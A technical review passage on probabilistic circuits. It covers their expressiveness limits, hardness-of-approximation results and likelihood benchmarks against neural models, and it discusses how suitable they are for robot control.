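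Deterministic circuits can need exponentially more nodes than non-deterministic ones, even when they only have to approximate a distribution. Leland and Choi (2025) showed this in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, using a distribution over n × n grids of bits. A grid passes the row test if the number of rows whose sum is divisible by three is odd, and the column test works the same way for columns. The distribution gives positive probability to grids that pass at least one test. A circuit with on the order of n² nodes can represent it, using one small branch for each test and a sum node on top. This circuit is not deterministic, because both branches can be non-zero when a grid passes both tests. Leland and Choi proved that every deterministic circuit within a total variation distance of about 1/16 of this distribution has a size exponential in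 n.

The exponential gap applies to specially constructed functions, and learned deterministic circuits often show no such penalty. In *Learning Selective Sum-Product Networks* (2014), Peharz, Gens and Domingos found that deterministic SPNs competed well with the best methods of the time. One advantage of these networks is that, with complete data, their best weights can be computed exactly. The weight of each branch is the share of its node's training examples that take that branch. Other circuits need an iterative search that may stop at poor weights.

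### Circuits with negative weights

The lower bound for spanning trees assumes that terms cannot cancel, but the determinant that counts the trees uses subtraction. *Negations are powerful even in small depth* (2025) shows that a single subtraction between two shallow circuits with non-negative weights can replace an exponentially large circuit that has only non-negative weights. *Derandomized Sunflowers and Radical Lower Bounds* (2026) gives a function that has a small circuit with subtraction, and proves that without subtraction even computing a power of the function takes an exponentially large circuit.

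A circuit with negative weights can output a negative number, which is not a probability. Squared circuits avoid this by defining the probability as proportional to f(x)², where f is the circuit's output. For two bits, the circuit f = x₁ − x₂ gives 0 when the bits are equal and 1 or −1 when they differ, so its square describes two bits that always differ. Summing f² over some variables requires multiplying the circuit by itself. This is efficient if the circuit is structured-decomposable, but squaring can still turn a circuit with 10,000 edges into one with about 100 million.

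Squaring can make a circuit exponentially smaller or exponentially larger, depending on the distribution. In *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits*, Wang and Van den Broeck (2024) consider a distribution in which the probability of a string of bits is proportional to one plus the binary number it encodes. An ordinary circuit needs only one term per bit, but a squared circuit has to produce the square roots √1, √2, √3 and so on. They prove that the squared circuit must be exponentially large, using the fact that the square roots of different primes are not rational combinations of one another.

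The Inception PC addresses this by summing several squared circuits and allowing complex weights. It includes both families as special cases, and its marginals can be computed in quadratic time. On tabular data and small images, it fit the data better than either family, even with equal computing time.

Each extension gives up some of the abilities that certificates depend on.

| Circuit | Added freedom | Cost of marginals | What it loses |
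|---|---|---|---|
| Not deterministic | Branches may overlap | Linear | Fast MAP queries, fast check of joint decisions |
| Decomposable, not structured | Branches may split variables differently | Linear | Cheap products and distances between circuits |
| Squared | Negative weights | Quadratic | Exact one-pass bounds for weight errors |
| Inception PC | Sums of squares, complex weights | Quadratic | Exact one-pass bounds for weight errors |

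The last two losses arise because the one-pass bounds for credal SPNs rely on non-negative weights. Negative weights also don't help with MAP queries that rely on determinism. In a deterministic circuit, only one term is non-zero for any full input, so squaring the output squares each weight. An ordinary circuit of the same size can therefore represent the same distribution.

According to *A Quantum Information Theoretic Approach to Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025), dropping structured decomposability can make circuits exponentially smaller. The paper constructs circuits that have negative weights and do not need this property.

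### Approximating an arbitrary distribution

Leland and Choi proved that accepting a small error in exchange for a compact model does not help in general. Their result covers many f-divergences, a family of measures of difference between probability distributions that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For total variation, constructing an approximation with tractable marginals is NP-hard for any error below 1/4.

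The proof starts from a logical formula over X₁, …, Xₙ and adds a variable Y. Let P be the uniform distribution over the settings with Y = 1 that satisfy the formula, plus the single setting with Y = 0 and every Xᵢ = 1. If the formula has no solution, then P(Y = 1) = 0. If it has M solutions, then P(Y = 1) = M/(M + 1), which is at least 1/2. An approximation Q within 1/4 of P has Q(Y = 1) below 1/4 in the first case and above 1/4 in the second. One marginal query to Q would show whether the formula has a solution, so a fast way to build Q would give a fast way to solve every satisfiability problem. The argument uses no property of circuits except fast marginals, so it applies to any model with fast marginals.

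The theorem shows that no tool can quickly compile every model of an environment into a tractable one with a guaranteed small error, but it does not show that any particular environment is hard. The distributions in the proof encode difficult logical puzzles, whereas a robot's readings come from physical causes that often affect only a few sensors each. With ten yes/no sensors and one yes/no obstacle variable, there are only 2,048 combinations, and a circuit can list them all.

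A small overall error may still be too large for a controller. Leland and Choi show that an approximation within ε in total variation gives every marginal, and the probability of the best MAP answer, to within ε, but this guarantee does not extend to conditional probabilities. Suppose a fault code appears in one reading out of 1,000, and an obstacle is present in 90% of those cases. A model that puts the obstacle probability at zero whenever the code appears can be within 0.0009 of the true distribution in total variation. A controller that conditions on its readings would then keep driving when the code appears, even though it should brake.

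### How well circuits fit images and text

Researchers often measure how well a model fits images in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to an image, divided by the number of colour values in the image. Lower values mean a better fit. The table combines results from *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (2025) and *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (Shao and Liu, 2026) for ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels.

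| Model | Kind | Year | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPC | Circuit | 2024 | 5.08 | 5.05 |
| Monarch circuit | Circuit | 2025 | 4.62 | 4.33 |
| Hidden Chow–Liu tree | Circuit | 2026 | 4.64 | – |
| RealNVP | Neural | 2017 | 4.28 | 3.98 |
| Glow | Neural | 2018 | 4.09 | 3.81 |
| VDM | Neural | 2021 | 3.72 | 3.40 |

The best circuits in the table still score worse than a neural model from 2017. Some papers report figures near 4.0 for circuits, but these use a colour conversion that discards information. A 32 × 32 image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap of 0.90 bits per value between the Monarch circuit and VDM adds up to about 2,800 bits per image. The approximation theorem concerns far smaller errors, since a Kullback–Leibler divergence below an eighth of a nat, or 0.18 bits, guarantees a total variation below 1/4.

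Part of the gap comes from how researchers apply the circuits. The Monarch circuit models each 8 × 8 pixel patch of an image separately, and Shao and Liu's model does the same with 16 × 16 quadrants, so neither can represent an edge that continues from one patch into the next.

Circuits do better on text when the vocabulary is small. On text8, which consists of lower-case letters and spaces, the Monarch circuit needed 1.57 bits per character. Two diffusion models, which generate text by gradually removing noise, needed at most 1.61 and 1.47. The circuit generated a sample about 200 times as fast as the diffusion model that needed at most 1.61. With a vocabulary of 8,192 word pieces, the circuit did much worse than both. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options at each step, was 190, compared with at most 138 and 40 for the diffusion models.

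### Structure or training?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, attribute the gap in language modelling to two features of the circuits, one of which is how they produce predictions. A circuit with k hidden states predicts the next word by taking a weighted average of k fixed distributions, so with two states, at most two different words can ever receive a probability near 1. A transformer computes a score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities. Even with two hidden units, it can give any one of many words a probability near 1, because the words' weight vectors can point in different directions around a circle.

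Replacing the averages with scores brought the performance of a hidden Markov model, a simple kind of circuit, close to that of a small transformer on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text. A gap remained on a larger dataset. The modified model also needs more than sums and products to convert scores into probabilities, and it no longer has the structure that makes marginals efficient to compute.

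The other feature is that a structured-decomposable circuit combines variables in the same order for every input, whereas the connections a transformer makes between words depend on the input. Zhao and colleagues tested this on artificial sequences in which each symbol depended either on a neighbour or on a distant position.

| Data | Circuit wired for neighbours | Circuit wired for distant positions | Transformer |
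|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring dependence | 3.16 | 6.28 | 3.02 |
| Distant dependence | 6.30 | 3.14 | 3.02 |

The circuit nearly matched the transformer with the right wiring, but its loss doubled with the wrong one. A circuit that combined both wirings under one sum node outperformed either alone on mixed artificial data, reducing the average loss from 6.22 to 5.43 nats per symbol, but it brought no improvement on the Penn Treebank.

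There is weaker evidence that fixed connections matter as much for real text. When Zhao and colleagues forced transformers to use them, the loss on the Penn Treebank rose only from 3.82 to 3.83 or 3.87. Fixed connections may also be less of a handicap in control, where engineers often know which quantities affect one another. Unlike the links between words, which change from sentence to sentence, the link between a robot's radar and camera stays the same because both respond to the same obstacle at every step.

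Shao and Liu give reasons to blame training rather than limited capacity. They measured how much information one part of an image carries about the rest according to the trained circuit. A hidden variable with h states connecting the two parts can carry at most log₂ h bits, so the limit with 2,048 states is 11 bits. Neural estimates of the dependence in the real images were at least 8.37 bits on average, but the trained circuits captured only 3.62 bits. Each doubling of h raised the limit by one bit but the captured dependence by only 0.23 bits.

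Shao and Liu also prove that if all the hidden states start out identical, standard training methods never separate them in exact arithmetic, so the starting weights matter. But better training might not fill the unused capacity, because the 11-bit limit applies to each division of the image separately, and one circuit may be unable to come near it for all divisions at once.

Better methods have improved how well probabilistic circuits fit data and reduced the computation they need. *Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning* (2025) adjusts each node in proportion to its responsibility for a training example, which made training faster and improved the fit. Monarch circuits replace large weight matrices with products of sparse ones. With 262,144 hidden states, this cuts the arithmetic per symbol by a factor of 256 and the memory for training from 288 to 65 gigabytes. Shao and Liu's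 circuit, with 512 hidden states, fits nearly as well as the Monarch circuit with 16,384, although its larger patches may explain part of this.

The remaining gap is much larger than the recent gains. Choosing a better tree and better starting weights improved Shao and Liu's circuit by 0.011 bits per dimension, about 1% of its distance from VDM. Adding hidden states also helps less as the circuit grows. Going from 16 to 32 improved the log-likelihood of a quadrant by 97 nats, but going from 512 to 1,024 improved it by only 13. Matching VDM would take almost 500 more nats. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (2026) describes the same diminishing returns and notes that they have led researchers to combine circuits with neural components.

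Better training and hardware therefore seem unlikely to close the gap for images unless the models also change. This judgement rests on the trend, because no separation theorem shows that natural images require large circuits.

### From fit to accuracy

Peharz is more favourable, writing that tractable models often compete well with intractable ones or outperform them. Whether they do depends on the task. *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (Braun, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2025) used a circuit to compress data into short codes and a neural network to reconstruct it. The codes were competitive with those of purely neural systems and held up better when parts of the input were missing. For a robot with an unreliable camera, that advantage could matter more than a few tenths of a bit per dimension.

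The likelihood results are weak evidence of how accurately tractable models classify images. Neither Shao and Liu nor the Monarch paper reports classification accuracy, and a classifier needs to capture only the differences between classes. In the hybrid systems for traffic signs and road scenes, a neural network processes the pixels, so their high accuracy shows that a circuit can reason well about a few symbols, but not that it could replace the network.

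On tabular data, where tree-based methods are strong competitors to deep networks, a circuit can be as accurate as a decision tree. If each split tests one feature, the conversion used in generative forests produces a circuit that makes the same predictions as the tree on complete inputs. The conversion does not work for the trees that Chang and colleagues extract from neural controllers, because those trees test weighted sums of several inputs, which a decomposable circuit cannot generally represent with a single split.

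### What a controller needs

Neither Trifle nor the work on probabilistic logic shields compares the returns of a circuit alone with those of a neural network alone on the same control task. Trifle gets its higher returns by adding a circuit to a transformer, and the shields add a circuit to a neural controller, so the experiments do not measure how much return a controller would lose if a circuit replaced its network. A fair test would also compare models with similar guarantees, since certified training lowers a neural network's accuracy and robust training worsens a circuit's fit to clean data.

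Without such tests, the number of variables is a rough guide to how much a circuit's limited expressiveness matters. It matters little when the circuit combines a few sensor readings into a decision to brake. Modelling the robot's motion is harder, even with few variables. Six state variables with 100 levels each have 10¹² combinations, too many to list, so the circuit must exploit structure in the dynamics.

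Shao and Liu's limit of log₂ h bits gives a rough estimate of how large a circuit must be. Suppose a circuit uses one hidden variable to carry the robot's state from each moment to the next. In a 40-metre aisle, tracking position to the nearest centimetre takes 4,000 hidden states. Adding 100 levels of speed raises this to 400,000, close to the 524,288 in the largest Monarch circuit for text. With steps of 10 centimetres and 20 levels of speed, 8,000 states are enough. If the motion is nearly linear, a single leaf with a joint Gaussian distribution over the present and next states can replace all these hidden states, because the marginals of a Gaussian are easy to compute.

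The precision the robot needs depends on how close it gets to obstacles. An error of 10 centimetres hardly matters if the robot brakes several metres before an obstacle, but it could cause a collision when the robot docks at a shelf. If the controller has to work directly from camera images, its input has thousands of variables again, and it becomes a practical problem that circuits model images poorly.
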